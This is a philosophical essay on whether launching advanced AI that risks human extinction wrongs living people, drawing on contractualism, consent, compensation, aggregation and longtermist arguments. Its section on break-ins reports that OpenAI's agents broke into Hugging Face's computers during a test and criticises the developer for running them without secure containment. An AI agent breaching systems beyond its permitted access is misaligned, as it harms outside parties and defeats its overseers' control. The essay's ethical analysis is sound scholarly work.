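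Smith adds two cases. In the first, the threshold is one in 500,000, and the man picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. The woman's risk is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but a bystander is still permitted to stop him. The second case comes from David McCarthy. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the threshold lies between the two risks, only dumping it in the pond infringes anyone's rights, although dumping it in the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody.

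McCarthy concludes that imposing any risk on others, however small, infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can make the infringement permissible. Smith replies that wanting toast is a very poor reason to infringe a right, and that rights are worth little if such a reason can justify infringing them.

Perhaps the difference is that the roulette player means to endanger the woman and the person making toast does not. Holm, in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, defends a variant of this view, on which the player acts wrongly because the risk to her is one of his reasons for acting. Smith answers both views with the example of a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers him toast if he plays the 100,000-revolver game on a sleeping neighbour, and he agrees. He only wants breakfast, but his act is hardly better than the original player's. This reply matters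 for AI because developers don't want the danger for its own sake either.

Smith's own approach distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A fatal toaster fire would call for a special explanation, but the revolver firing would not. A catastrophic AI launch could resemble either case. It would resemble the revolver if, as many safety researchers believe, advanced systems tend to acquire harmful goals unless someone prevents it.

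A 10% risk of death would exceed any plausible threshold for acceptable risk, so the difficulty of choosing a threshold is little excuse for a launch in the ten-year case. That difficulty matters much more for a laboratory that can show its risk is one in a million.

### Decker's objection and fair exchanges of risk

Some advocates of AI use the driving example against their critics. Nicholas Decker's *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that deontologists can hardly oppose advanced AI without hypocrisy. They drive to work, they give people flu by talking to them, and playing outside could even give them the disease that ends humanity. The fact that AI risks other people's deaths therefore can't settle the question by itself. Decker thinks that critics who start to argue about how much risk is too much have accepted consequentialism.

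He is right that the mere presence of risk does not settle whether an act is permissible, but a person can care about the size of a risk without being a consequentialist. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, observes that people condemn driving with a one-in-ten chance of running over a pedestrian but accept a chance of one in a billion. Someone can use these odds to judge how seriously the driver endangers a pedestrian without accepting that the combined convenience of the driver and his passengers could outweigh the pedestrian's life.

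The two activities also differ in how much risk they impose on each person. Suppose a driver has a 1% chance of killing one person over his lifetime, spread evenly over a town of 100,000. Each resident's risk from him is one in ten million. The launch in the ten-year case exposes each of them to a risk a million times as great.

Hansson's answer depends less on size. He presumes that each person has a right not to be exposed to risks that others create, and asks what can override it. A greater benefit to somebody else is not enough, because a factory could then endanger its neighbours whenever the rest of the country gained more than the neighbours lost. Requiring a greater benefit to the exposed person is too strict, because she could then forbid a stranger from driving, which does nothing for her.

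But she may drive too, and an arrangement that lets everyone drive can leave her better off. Hansson extends this to exchanges of different risks. One family may live near a dangerous factory whose products it never buys, and use the products of a second factory that endangers another family. Hansson also requires the system to be fair. If one class did all the dangerous work and lived only slightly better than it would outside society, everyone would benefit, but the workers would still be treated unjustly. He concludes that nobody should expose a person to a risk except as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

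Hansson's test explains why driving is acceptable without deciding how much convenience a life is worth. Most drivers are also pedestrians, and they take tests, carry insurance and answer to courts. Only a few companies can create the danger from AI, but everyone shares it. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to build others is self-imposed. An AI launch could still pass the test if its benefits reached everyone and the people at risk had some say over the rules.

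The result also depends on what the launch is compared with. On the assumptions of the ten-year case, a young woman is better off with an immediate launch than in a world that never builds advanced AI, but worse off than with a ten-year wait. Hansson's workers were also better off than outside society and could still demand a fairer arrangement, and the young woman can likewise demand a safer launch if one is available.

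### Losing safe options

Hansson starts from the presumption against risk, which Oberdiek tries to explain in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012). Oberdiek draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an autonomous person needs a variety of options. Someone who lays traps in a wood removes the option of a safe walk there, even if a walker never steps on a trap or learns that they exist.

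Oberdiek defines risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would use. Rowe, in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, denies that risks in this sense harm anyone. If all the evidence suggests that a path is mined but there are no mines, every step along it is safe. A reviewer on the legal website Jotwell objects that an unnoticed risk limits what a person can do only in a metaphorical sense.

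These objections somewhat weaken the claim that risk is itself a harm. But a person can wrong someone without harming them, for instance by reading their diary and putting it back exactly where it was. The roulette player may wrong the sleeping woman in a similar way, by treating her life as his to gamble with.

Oberdiek's idea fits young people better than old ones. A healthy young woman can avoid the wood with the traps, but she cannot escape a fatal AI system, so the launch takes away the safe decade she would otherwise have had. An 85-year-old man would not have had a safe decade anyway, and the launch might create his only reasonably safe option.

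### Prospects beforehand and victims afterwards

*Contractualism*, as T. M. Scanlon developed it, holds that an act is right if it follows from principles that no individual could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so sparing any number of people a headache cannot outweigh saving one life. When an act is risky, contractualists have to decide which objections to compare.

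*Ex ante* contractualists, such as Frick (2015) in *Contractualism and social risk*, judge each person's prospects before anyone acts, while *ex post* contractualists consider what will happen to the people who end up worst off. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death.

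Rüger supposes that perfect health scores 10 and life with a paralysed leg scores 8. The risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child in expectation, so someone who cared only about one child, Ann, would choose it for her. The same is true for every other child, so Frick would use the risky vaccine. But about a thousand children will die if doctors use it. On the ex post view, a dead child's objection is far stronger than any objection to a paralysed leg, so doctors should use the safe vaccine.

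To apply both views to the ten-year case, suppose a 25-year-old woman has a 1% chance of dying of ordinary causes during the decade and an 85-year-old man has an 80% chance.

| | 25-year-old | 85-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death if developers launch now | 10% | 10% |
| Risk of ordinary death during a ten-year wait | 1% | 80% |
| Risk of living to see the later launch and dying in it | 5% | 1% |
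| Total risk if developers wait | 6% | 81% |

Ex ante, launching now adds about four percentage points to the woman's risk, while waiting adds 71 points to the man's. His objection to waiting is much stronger than hers to launching, so developers should launch. Even if they count only ordinary years, of which she has 60 left and he has six, he would lose about 4.3 expected years if they waited, and she would lose about 2.4 if they launched. But they cannot justify the launch to her the way Frick would justify the vaccine to Ann, because launching would not be best for her.

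On the ex post view, people can object to either option. A woman whom the launch kills can object that she would probably have lived if the developers had waited. If they wait, about one in a hundred 25-year-olds will die during the decade, and each will lose as much as she would. Some of these deaths are practically certain, whereas an immediate launch has only a 10% chance of killing anyone. An ex post contractualist who discounts an objection by the chance that anyone will be able to make it should therefore launch too. One who counts every possible objection at full strength has no reason to prefer either option.

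Looking at the victims thus gives the young woman less protection than one might expect, as long as a death from cancer and a death in a launch support equal objections. The result can change if the death in a launch is worse because somebody killed her. However, an immediate launch raises the old man's risk of being killed by AI from 1% to 10%, a larger increase than hers, and he would gladly accept it. His willingness seems to matter, and neither kind of contractualism has accounted for it so far.

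The ex ante and ex post views differ more sharply over a launch that would certainly kill one person in ten, chosen at random, and save the rest. Ex ante, this is no worse for anyone than a 10% chance that everybody dies, but ex post it would have 800 million victims.

Rüger thinks such cases count against Frick. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of which have extra-heavy glass. You must let him either shoot the hostage in the weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive with scars that lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her on both kinds of contractualism. If the boxes are opaque, the expected value of each hostage's life is about 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he scars 25, so on Frick's view you should let him kill. It is hard to believe that whether the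 boxes are opaque could make such a difference. The ex ante view also lets 25 small injuries outweigh a death, which contractualists wanted to avoid.

The ex ante view also has a problem at the other extreme, where the stakes for each person are very small. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay on charitable giving, points out that on this view the strength of a person's claim depends largely on what that person stands to gain. A programme that lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.001 percentage points would save 80,000 lives in expectation, but each person's claim to it would be tiny. A single patient with a treatable fatal illness would have a much stronger claim. In the ten-year case, the stakes for each person are large enough to avoid this problem.

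### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a family in a taxi. A bridge is starting to lift for a ship, and the driver asks if he should try to jump it. This would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would say no, since for a passenger with 40 years left, the risk amounts to an expected loss of nearly five months.

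Häggström compares the taxi driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's GPT-5. He thinks Altman had more reason for restraint than the driver, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model, the stakes are far greater, and the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people he puts at risk. The absence of a catastrophe when OpenAI released GPT-5 that month doesn't prove the decision was safe, since a risky decision can still turn out well.

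The taxi comparison works well for a product that saves people time, but less well for a system that might cure ageing, because Bostrom's heart patient is dying and the family in the taxi was not. On Bostrom's assumptions, a gamble with advanced AI can be a good bet for the average living person, while jumping the bridge is never a good bet. The point about asking the passengers still holds, because even a good bet needs the agreement of the people whose lives are at stake.

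Häggström does not demand zero risk. He takes very seriously that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he is unwilling to prohibit something on that basis alone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person choose a *Faust parameter*, the highest risk of extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström replies that the risk adds up if companies apply such a limit to each new model separately. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would probably be extinct.

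A person's Faust parameter also doesn't determine what they may do to others. Aaronson can accept a 2% risk for himself, but his neighbour might accept only one in a million. A research project at Stockholm University suggests that a right against risk should be stricter for people who are more averse to risk, since their caution shows how much they value what the right protects. If so, a developer's own appetite for risk doesn't affect what the neighbour can demand.

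Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in 1945, as a precedent. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but had not completely ruled it out, and they went ahead. We now know that it could not have happened. On Rowe's view, the uncertainty harmed nobody, but it seems fair for a farmer in 1945 to object that a few scientists decided for him that the remaining doubt was small enough.

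### Who would have to agree?

In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto. Giving everyone the same veto over AI would forbid almost any launch, since eight people would refuse even if only one in a billion did. Hansson warns that a veto for everyone would also stop people from driving or heating their homes with coal, because both endanger others. Häggström agrees that medical consent does not transfer well to large projects, and fears that vetoes would have halted the technological progress that made people rich.

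Häggström asks for collective consent. In his 2025 paper, this means democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he thinks nobody has met these conditions. In his later reply to Bostrom, he calls the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. An election in the United States would fall far short of that, since about 96% of the people at risk live elsewhere.

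A majority vote would make the decision much more legitimate, but the people who voted no would still not have consented. Suppose that 70% of living people voted to launch at a 10% risk. The other 2.4 billion would face the same danger, with 240 million expected deaths among them. Hansson, whom Häggström cites on this point, would not call this informed consent, because the people who voted no cannot opt out. Young children would have no vote, and they have the most years to lose.

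Democracies impose some risks, such as those of a new motorway, on people who voted against them. They usually do so within limits that protect the minority, and people who lose one vote may win the next, which would be impossible after an extinction. Häggström's majority therefore seems more plausible as a necessary condition for a launch than as a sufficient one.

Decker relies instead on *hypothetical consent*, the agreement people would give if someone asked them. He believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since people risk death every day for lesser pleasures. He does not say how large the risk could be. Surveys can provide evidence about whether he is right about what people want. Even if he is, a surgeon may rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted only because the patient cannot answer, whereas most of the people whom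 a launch would endanger can answer for themselves.

Hansson also objects that hypothetical agreement can justify imposing a risk only if everyone would agree, and reasonable people follow different rules when they face uncertainty. One person might accept any gamble that improves her life expectancy, while another might refuse to risk a good life for a better one. Theorists can stipulate that all the imagined voters follow the same rule, but then the conclusion follows from the rule, and the voters' agreement adds no further justification.

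The hardest case for anyone who demands consent is one where a dying patient accepts the risk and others refuse it. Suppose the taxi carries a man having a heart attack who will die unless the car crosses the bridge at once. The jump has a 10% chance of killing all four people in the car. The patient and the driver want to jump, but the two healthy passengers do not. Jumping leads to 0.4 expected deaths and stopping leads to one, but the driver should obviously let the two passengers out first if he can.

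Nobody can opt out of the risk from an AI launch. The patient can consent only for himself, just as he could not sign a consent form for the patient in the next bed. His need still counts, and if the risk to the other passengers were one in a million, most people would probably tell the driver to go. If it were 10%, the healthy passengers would have a strong claim that the driver should not gamble with their lives to save one person. The patient has a much better case for taking an experimental drug that AI helped design, if the drug endangers only him.

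Someone might object that delay needs consent too, since nobody asked the dying whether they wanted to wait. But developers do not impose a patient's illness, whereas they do impose the risk of a launch. This reply does not apply to a government that blocks harmless medical research.

### Lost work, break-ins and compensation

AI development imposes burdens besides the risk of extinction on people who never agreed to it. Häggström expects even successful AI to wreak havoc in every sector of the labour market, and he thinks this alone makes it unjust to proceed without democratic consent. Suppose AI replaces a translator who earns $40,000 a year and has 15 years left before retirement, and she never finds other paid work. She loses $600,000 in earnings, and perhaps also a craft she spent decades learning.

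The translator's loss is large, but it's less clear that anyone has wronged her. A baker who loses his customers to a better bakery has no claim against it, because he never had a right to their business. Her best complaint is about the whole arrangement. If AI makes society much richer while she bears a large share of the losses, the arrangement fails Hansson's requirement of fairness, even if every company competed honestly. Governments could meet most of this complaint by compensating her out of the gains. But she is no better off if the gains are large enough to compensate her and nobody pays her.

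A break-in, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, wrongs a company even if the damage is slight, because the company owns its computers, whereas the translator did not own the customers who left. OpenAI did not intend the attack, but a developer that runs capable agents without secure containment imposes a risk on outsiders who get little or nothing in return. After one such incident, developers can no longer claim that the next was unforeseeable.

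Nozick saw two ways to treat risky acts: forbid them, or allow them and compensate the victims. Compensation suits some break-ins by AI agents fairly well, since the developer can pay for repairs, investigation and lost business. But payment afterwards does not make the intrusion permissible. The hiker who broke a cabin window in a blizzard had to pay for the glass, but he was justified in breaking it because he would otherwise have died. No such emergency justifies agents breaking into a company's computers during a test. If payment were enough, a rich developer could breach other people's security without asking, as long as it paid them, and everyone else would have to worry about being next.

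*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why society owes compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices. On their view, if a practice was in a woman's interest beforehand, she had no objection to it then, and later bad luck does not give her one. Ex post contractualists can appeal to the harm she actually suffered. This gives their view a considerable advantage in cases such as lost work, where many people gain a little and some lose their livelihoods.

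Compensation cannot make up for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Developers could in principle pay people in advance, and giving $1,000 to every living person would cost $8 trillion. But paying someone who has refused the gamble does not mean she has consented to it.

### Does concern for the far future hide these harms?

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain that it does. They are concerned about discrimination by algorithms, the working conditions of people who train AI, and the spread of data centres into European communities. They also take long-term risks seriously but object, much as Barnett does, that longtermists' calculations make any present injury look trivial, even a violation of human rights.

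Loi and colleagues argue that these calculations only appear neutral. A future population is easy to put into a formula, while dignity and justice are not, so the method gives more weight to what can be counted. It may also miss slower routes to disaster, such as rights violations that could weaken democracies until governments can no longer cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They add that speculative risks are convenient for AI companies, because worrying about them costs little in the near term, and note that the foundation Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment.

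Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, had already answered similar complaints from other critics. He argued that attention is not necessarily fixed, and that concern about one danger from AI may make people more interested in the others. He cites two early studies. One found that attention and resources for present-day AI harms rose substantially in 2023, after a surge of publicity about extinction risk. The other was an experiment in which people who first read about catastrophic risks showed greater support for dealing with present problems. Häggström accepts that neither study is conclusive, since many other things happened in 2023. He also observes that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from people who work on present harms.

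The studies are a better reply to the complaint about attention than to the complaint about method. A longtermist who only maximises expected value would rank almost any present injury below a small change in the risk of extinction, however much publicity both received. But the case for slowing AI does not have to depend on such calculations. Häggström himself now regards the far future as an impractical detour, because an AI catastrophe within a few years would kill the people he is talking to. Someone who objects to that danger on behalf of living people can object to the attack on Hugging Face for much the same reason, since in both cases a developer exposed outsiders to a risk without asking them.

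## Whether enough future lives can override a living person's rights

Some longtermists think a tiny reduction in extinction risk matters more than an injury to someone alive today. They add up small gains to a vast number of people and expect the total to outweigh any objection one person could raise. Some philosophers deny that gains to different people can be added up this way. Others accept the addition but doubt that any total can justify violating a right, or think that only a very large one can.

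### Do claims add up?

John Taurek doubted that the number of people saved matters at all. He imagined someone with a supply of a drug that six people need to survive. David needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five, because five deaths seem worse than one. Taurek asked for whom they are worse, as Moreno (2022) explains in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* Giving the drug to the five is better for each of them but worse for David. No single person suffers all five deaths, so there is no one for whom the larger number is worse.

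T. M. Scanlon's doubts are narrower. In his example, Jones is stuck under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him right away only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thinks they should free him however many people are watching, because he compares complaints one person at a time and no single viewer's complaint comes close to Jones's.

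Perhaps this is because no amount of annoyance is as bad as Jones's pain. Mogensen repeats a well-known argument against that explanation. A large crowd suffering slightly milder pain than Jones's would be worse than Jones suffering alone, and a much larger crowd suffering slightly milder pain than that would be worse still. After enough steps, the pain is only the annoyance of missing a football match. If every step makes things worse, the annoyance of enough viewers is worse than Jones's agony.

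Mogensen accepts this and still thinks the rescuers should free Jones. He argues that even if "worse than" follows such chains, what people ought to do does not. A bystander should divert a train from five people towards one, killing her. The bystander should also let five people die rather than push someone in front of the train and leave her with terrible injuries. But if the choice is between diverting the train towards a woman and pushing her in front of it, pushing is better, since she survives. So a person can believe that benefits add up when judging outcomes without believing that they add up when deciding what to do.

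Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle view, on which only claims of comparable strength add up. Saving ten people from complete paralysis can outweigh saving one from death, but curing any number of headaches cannot. His reason is that a person may refuse to become paralysed to save a stranger's life, but may not refuse to put up with a headache to do so. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, turns this into a test. A smaller claim counts against a larger one only if a person may refuse to bear the smaller loss when bearing it would spare someone else the larger one.

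### One life against a trillion small chances

Suppose that killing an innocent woman would reduce the risk of dying young by one in a billion for each of a trillion other people. That would save 1,000 lives in expectation, so if all claims add up, theirs together outweigh her claim to stay alive.

Suppose killing one person would give each of a trillion others a one-in-a-billion chance of being saved. On Voorhoeve's view, whether their claims can outweigh hers depends largely on whether they are judged by people's prospects beforehand or by what happens afterwards. Judged beforehand, each claim is too weak to count against hers, just as a one-in-a-billion risk of dying on the walk to a pond does not justify leaving a child to drown there. Judged afterwards, the answer depends on whether the risks are linked. If they are independent, about 1,000 people will live because she was killed, and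 each has as much at stake as she does. If the trillion all live or die together, killing her has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all and will almost certainly save nobody.

| Which claims add up | Separate risks | Everyone lives or dies together |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Her claim loses | Her claim loses |
| Comparable ones, judged by prospects | Her claim wins | Her claim wins |
| Comparable ones, judged by outcomes | Her claim loses | Her claim wins |

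The table treats her claim as an ordinary claim to stay alive. If she also has a right not to be killed, her claim may win in every case.

Extinction is a linked risk, and Curran uses this against longtermism. In her example, a philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, each of whom has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that chance, which saves 50 lives in expectation. But the risks are linked because the catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, so the research has a 99.99995% chance of making no difference. The philanthropist cannot tell the ten patients that he expects to save 50 others by letting them die. Curran concludes that anyone who rejects full aggregation has to treat the patients. In *Longtermism and the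 Complaints of Future People*, she compares saving 5,000 lives in expectation with treating a single patient, and she thinks contractualists should still treat the patient if the risks are linked.

A longtermist could answer that a death in a catastrophe is as bad as any other death, so the claims are comparable, and that the discount for low probability should come after that comparison. Curran replies by imagining an island with one inhabitant. A new flight path over it would save many passengers time but add a minute risk that a plane falls on her. If her possible death counted in full when deciding which claims are comparable, the passengers' convenience would not count, and it would always be wrong to open the route.

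Curran's argument depends on most people having little effect on the far future. It works well against a donor who lets patients die to shift the odds of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, but much less well in the ten-year case, where waiting lowers the risk from 10% to 5%. Nobody has to accept a 5% chance of death to save a stranger, so a claim to a five-point increase in the chance of survival passes her test, and claims of that size can be added together. Doubts about aggregation are therefore a better objection to longtermist charity than to a government that delays a launch for the sake of future people.

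### Do people who might never exist have claims?

Curran assumes, for simplicity, that future people have the same claims as anyone else. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, grants them weaker claims. In one example, Lisa has a million dollars for medical care. She can save one patient's life or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments in at least a million people over several centuries. Anyone who doubts aggregation should save the patient. Heikkinen suggests that the survival of humanity may be like Lisa's foundation. On this account, coming into existence benefits a person, but less than escaping extreme poverty does, so even a guaranteed future full of happy people would amount to many moderate benefits.

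The comparison is hard to accept because it seems easier to defend a strong claim to existence, or no claim, than one of middling strength. If existence benefits someone, the benefit is presumably their whole life, which is more than an escape from poverty. If it does not benefit them, because without it there would have been nobody to miss out, they have no claim to it.

Mogensen thinks future lives give people an unusual kind of reason. He imagines that Hiroko can conceive a child now, who will be born blind, or wait a year and conceive a different child, who will be able to see. He assumes that blindness makes a life go less well. Most people think she ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better but doubts that it is a duty. She may have the blind child rather than no child if this is her only chance, and she may also have no child rather than a sighted one. Anyone who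 says she may not have the blind child rather than the sighted one has to explain why, and he finds none of the usual explanations convincing.

He then supposes that Hiroko faces the same choice repeatedly. If she may have the blind child once, she may presumably do so each time. The total value lost can then be arbitrarily large without her ever having a duty to wait. Repetition can make a permissible act wrong when it deprives other people of something, as when a million anglers each take one fish and empty a lake. Hiroko deprives nobody of anything, however often she makes this choice.

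Mogensen calls the resulting position the *Non-Requiring View*. Like the soft version of the procreation asymmetry, it holds that good future lives can justify an act but never require it. On this view, axiological longtermism may be true while deontic longtermism is false, however much value the future holds.

### Bad verdicts elsewhere

Refusing to add up small chances has implausible implications for ordinary public policy. Curran imagines a city of ten million people below a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would make them safe, saving 5,000 lives in expectation. For the same money, the government could treat Donald, a dying patient in another city. The reasoning that favoured the philanthropist's ten patients implies that the government should treat Donald, but almost everyone would want it to protect the city. Mogensen similarly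 finds it extremely implausible that saving one identified patient should take priority over a vaccination campaign that would save millions.

Curran partly answers this by judging whole programmes instead of single projects. A government that protects many places from volcanoes, floods and earthquakes will almost certainly save lives eventually, and it can tell Donald so. She doubts that longtermists can give the same answer. If each of their projects had an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, they would need about 700,000 projects for an even chance that at least one succeeded.

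She also admits that the answer has gaps. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth funding, but a claim based on that chance is still weaker than Donald's. Letting comparable claims add up would fix this, but it would not stop someone from attaching a useless project to a successful programme and using the programme's record to justify it.

Greaves and MacAskill raised a related objection. A single vote, or a single soldier's decision to fight in the Second World War, hardly affects any other individual's prospects, yet people sometimes have a duty to vote or fight. Heikkinen replies that small benefits matter and are set aside only when they compete with something much more serious. For example, a voter who finds a dying man on the way to the polling station should stop and help him.

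Heikkinen concedes, however, that an identified person's claim can't have absolute priority, and so stipulates in one example that the longtermist option is better in expectation but not overwhelmingly so. With 10²³ future lives, it will nearly always be overwhelmingly better. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against sceptics about aggregation rather than try to accommodate them, because reducing extinction risk is too central to longtermism to give up. Curran suspects that no consistent theory can give everyone what they want. She would stop a train to save a man on the track, however many passengers that delayed, but she also wants a theory that at least permits spending on rare catastrophes.

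### The claims of people dying now

Barnett's figure of 680 million deaths during a ten-year pause is also a sum, so it should get the same scrutiny. Suppose an engineer who joins an AI company has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing a cure for everything forward by a year. At 62 million deaths a year, she saves 62 lives in expectation, but each dying patient gains only a one-in-a-million chance of being saved. If she could instead become a surgeon and be certain to save one particular patient, Curran's reasoning favours surgery. Someone who dismisses future people because each has only a tiny chance of benefiting must therefore also dismiss much of the humanitarian case for working on AI.

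The launch decision in the ten-year case affects people's prospects far more. Launching now lowers an 85-year-old man's risk of death over the period by about 71 percentage points and raises a 25-year-old woman's by about four. If only the strongest claim counted, the old man's claim would prevail, even if he were the only old man in the world and launching added four points to the risk for each of eight billion young people, which would mean 320 million expected deaths. That cannot be right, and this case is a better argument for adding up claims than anything about the far future.

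Nobody has to take a 4% risk of death to save a stranger, so the young woman's claim is comparable with the old man's. About 18 claims like hers balance one like his. About seven are enough if a death in the launch, because somebody caused it, counts twice as much as a death from illness.

### The argument from high stakes

Even if benefits to future people do add up, a longtermist still has to show that anyone is obliged to provide them. Greaves and MacAskill offer what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. It relies on the idea of a *personal prerogative*, a permission to give one's own interests extra weight. The argument runs as follows:

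1. When a great deal of value is at stake, no serious constraint applies and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today are of this kind.
3. In those decisions, people therefore ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
4. In those decisions, by axiological strong longtermism, the options close to the best overall are also close to the best for the far future.
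5. In those decisions, people therefore ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future.

*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the first premise "extremely modest". It points out that moderate deontologists already let serious constraints give way when enough is at stake, and this premise covers only cases without serious constraints. The essay adds that good people want to act well, not merely do their duty, so a reason can settle what to do even if nobody would call the act obligatory.

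The case of Jones is a problem for the first premise. Freeing him violates nobody's rights and requires little of the rescuers, but with enough viewers, the value at stake can be arbitrarily large. The premise would then require the rescuers to leave him there. It is false even if they are only permitted, not obliged, to free him. Mogensen uses the case to reject an earlier version of the principle, but he does not think it is decisive, because a flourishing future is not a trivial benefit like an uninterrupted football match. Greaves and MacAskill could restrict the premise to serious benefits without weakening their argument much.

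Their second premise fits both a philanthropist choosing between charities and a laboratory considering whether to wait. Waiting would lose the laboratory money, but it would violate nobody's rights, and the lost profits are minor compared with the future of humanity. The argument therefore implies that the laboratory ought to wait if waiting would make the future safer. A laboratory cannot use the same argument to justify an early launch, because exposing everyone to a 10% risk of death would violate a serious constraint.

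Mogensen and Heikkinen were responding to a bolder 2019 version, in which constraints tend to become insignificant as the stakes rise. Only a principle like this would allow future lives to override a living person's rights. The later version does not cover actions that a serious constraint forbids.

### Where a constraint gives way

*Threshold deontologists* think that killing an innocent person is wrong even when it would do somewhat more good than harm, but permissible when it would do enough good. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, gives a simple version in which killing someone is forbidden unless it saves at least 1,000 lives. The required number falls in proportion to the risk. In his example, Paola may not spin a wheel that will save 499 people but has a 50% chance of killing a bystander, because at that risk she must save at least 500. Frances Kamm describes such thresholds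 as degrees of inviolability. A person who may be killed only to save 1,000 lives is slightly more inviolable than one who may be killed to save 999.

An early launch falls far short of this threshold if only living people count. Compared with waiting, launching now in the ten-year case saves about 1.4 people for each extra expected killing. The ratio is about eight on Barnett's own figures. A threshold deontologist could therefore lower the threshold from 1,000 to ten and still forbid an early launch on either set of figures.

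Any such number looks arbitrary, since it is strange that adding one person to a crowd of 999 could make a murder permissible. A defender can say that the boundary is vague, like the one between a village and a town, but still useful. Portmore prefers a theory without a fixed limit, in which people must weigh the aim of not murdering anyone against their other aims. The number then follows from the weights given to these aims, which someone still has to defend.

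Nozick thought of rights as absolute limits but avoided the question of whether they hold in a catastrophe. Bernard Williams suggested that some situations may be beyond morality altogether. That offers little guidance about AI, where people are making decisions about catastrophe itself.

In most cases, the exact number of lives needed to override a person's rights hardly matters. Nobody may kill one patient to save five with her organs, whether the threshold is 900 lives or 1,100. The threshold matters much more for longtermists, because their estimates of future lives range from billions to more than 10²³, and a constraint that seems firm at the low end of that range can offer no protection at the high end.

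### Would 10²³ lives override every constraint?

Suppose there are 10²³ future lives and each counts fully towards the threshold. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then save 1,000 lives in expectation, which would be enough to justify killing an innocent person. Even if the threshold were a billion lives, the killing would be permitted if it lowered the risk by one part in 10¹⁴. Taking food from seven billion people to lower the risk by one in a billion would save about 14,000 future lives per victim in expectation, well over Portmore's limit.

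The result is even stranger if AI successors would be 1% better than human descendants, because an early launch then gains the equivalent of about 116 billion lives for each extra person it kills. In theory, all these killings would have to pass the threshold. In practice, nobody could measure changes of one part in 10²⁰, so any claim to have done so would almost certainly be wrong. This protects people from being killed on the basis of a bad calculation, but they would still have no complaint if the calculation were correct.

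It is far from clear that future lives should count in this way. Portmore describes the threshold sometimes as 1,000 lives saved and sometimes as 1,000 units of goodness, but creating people can add goodness without saving any lives. Suppose a stranger could create 1,000 happy people, who would otherwise never exist, by killing the hermit. Many who would permit killing him to save a million living people would be appalled by this. In a rescue, the killer can at least point to the people who would otherwise have died, whereas here nobody would have suffered if the hermit had lived.

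The Non-Requiring View doesn't guarantee that killing the hermit is wrong. If good future lives can justify acts in proportion to their value, enough of them might make the killing permissible, although never obligatory. Defenders of the view need to add that such reasons can justify some harms but not others. A couple's prospect of having a happy baby may justify giving their older children less attention, but it would not justify killing a neighbour to get a bigger house.

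If good future lives do not count but terrible ones do, killing everyone could prevent enough terrible lives to pass almost any threshold for overriding rights. Mogensen can avoid this much as Thomas does, by letting the good lives in a population justify creating the bad ones. McMahan considered and rejected a view on which the good things in a life can offset only harms to the same person. On that view, good lives could not offset the terrible ones.

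Capping the value of the future also keeps tiny reductions in extinction risk from overriding a living person's rights. If humanity's whole future mattered as much as the eight billion people now alive, a one-in-a-billion fall in the risk would be worth eight lives, too few to justify a killing. But a fall of five percentage points would be worth 400 million lives, which on Portmore's figures would justify up to 400,000 killings. The number is the same if only living people count, since each of them would be less likely to die. On any threshold view, then, averting a large enough threat to living people can override a person's rights, even if future generations don't count.

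Longtermists accept limits on what people may do for the future. Greaves and MacAskill set aside cases with serious constraints, and their standard example is someone deciding where to give money. According to Heikkinen, they also left room for other considerations in decisions about family and friends in the earlier version of their paper. Moreno notes that MacAskill gives weight to special relationships and reciprocity. These limits exclude the starvation policy from the stakes-sensitivity argument, but they don't explain why it would be wrong. A longtermist who believes in thresholds needs another reason to condemn it, such as a cap on the value of the future or a rule that only people with claims count.

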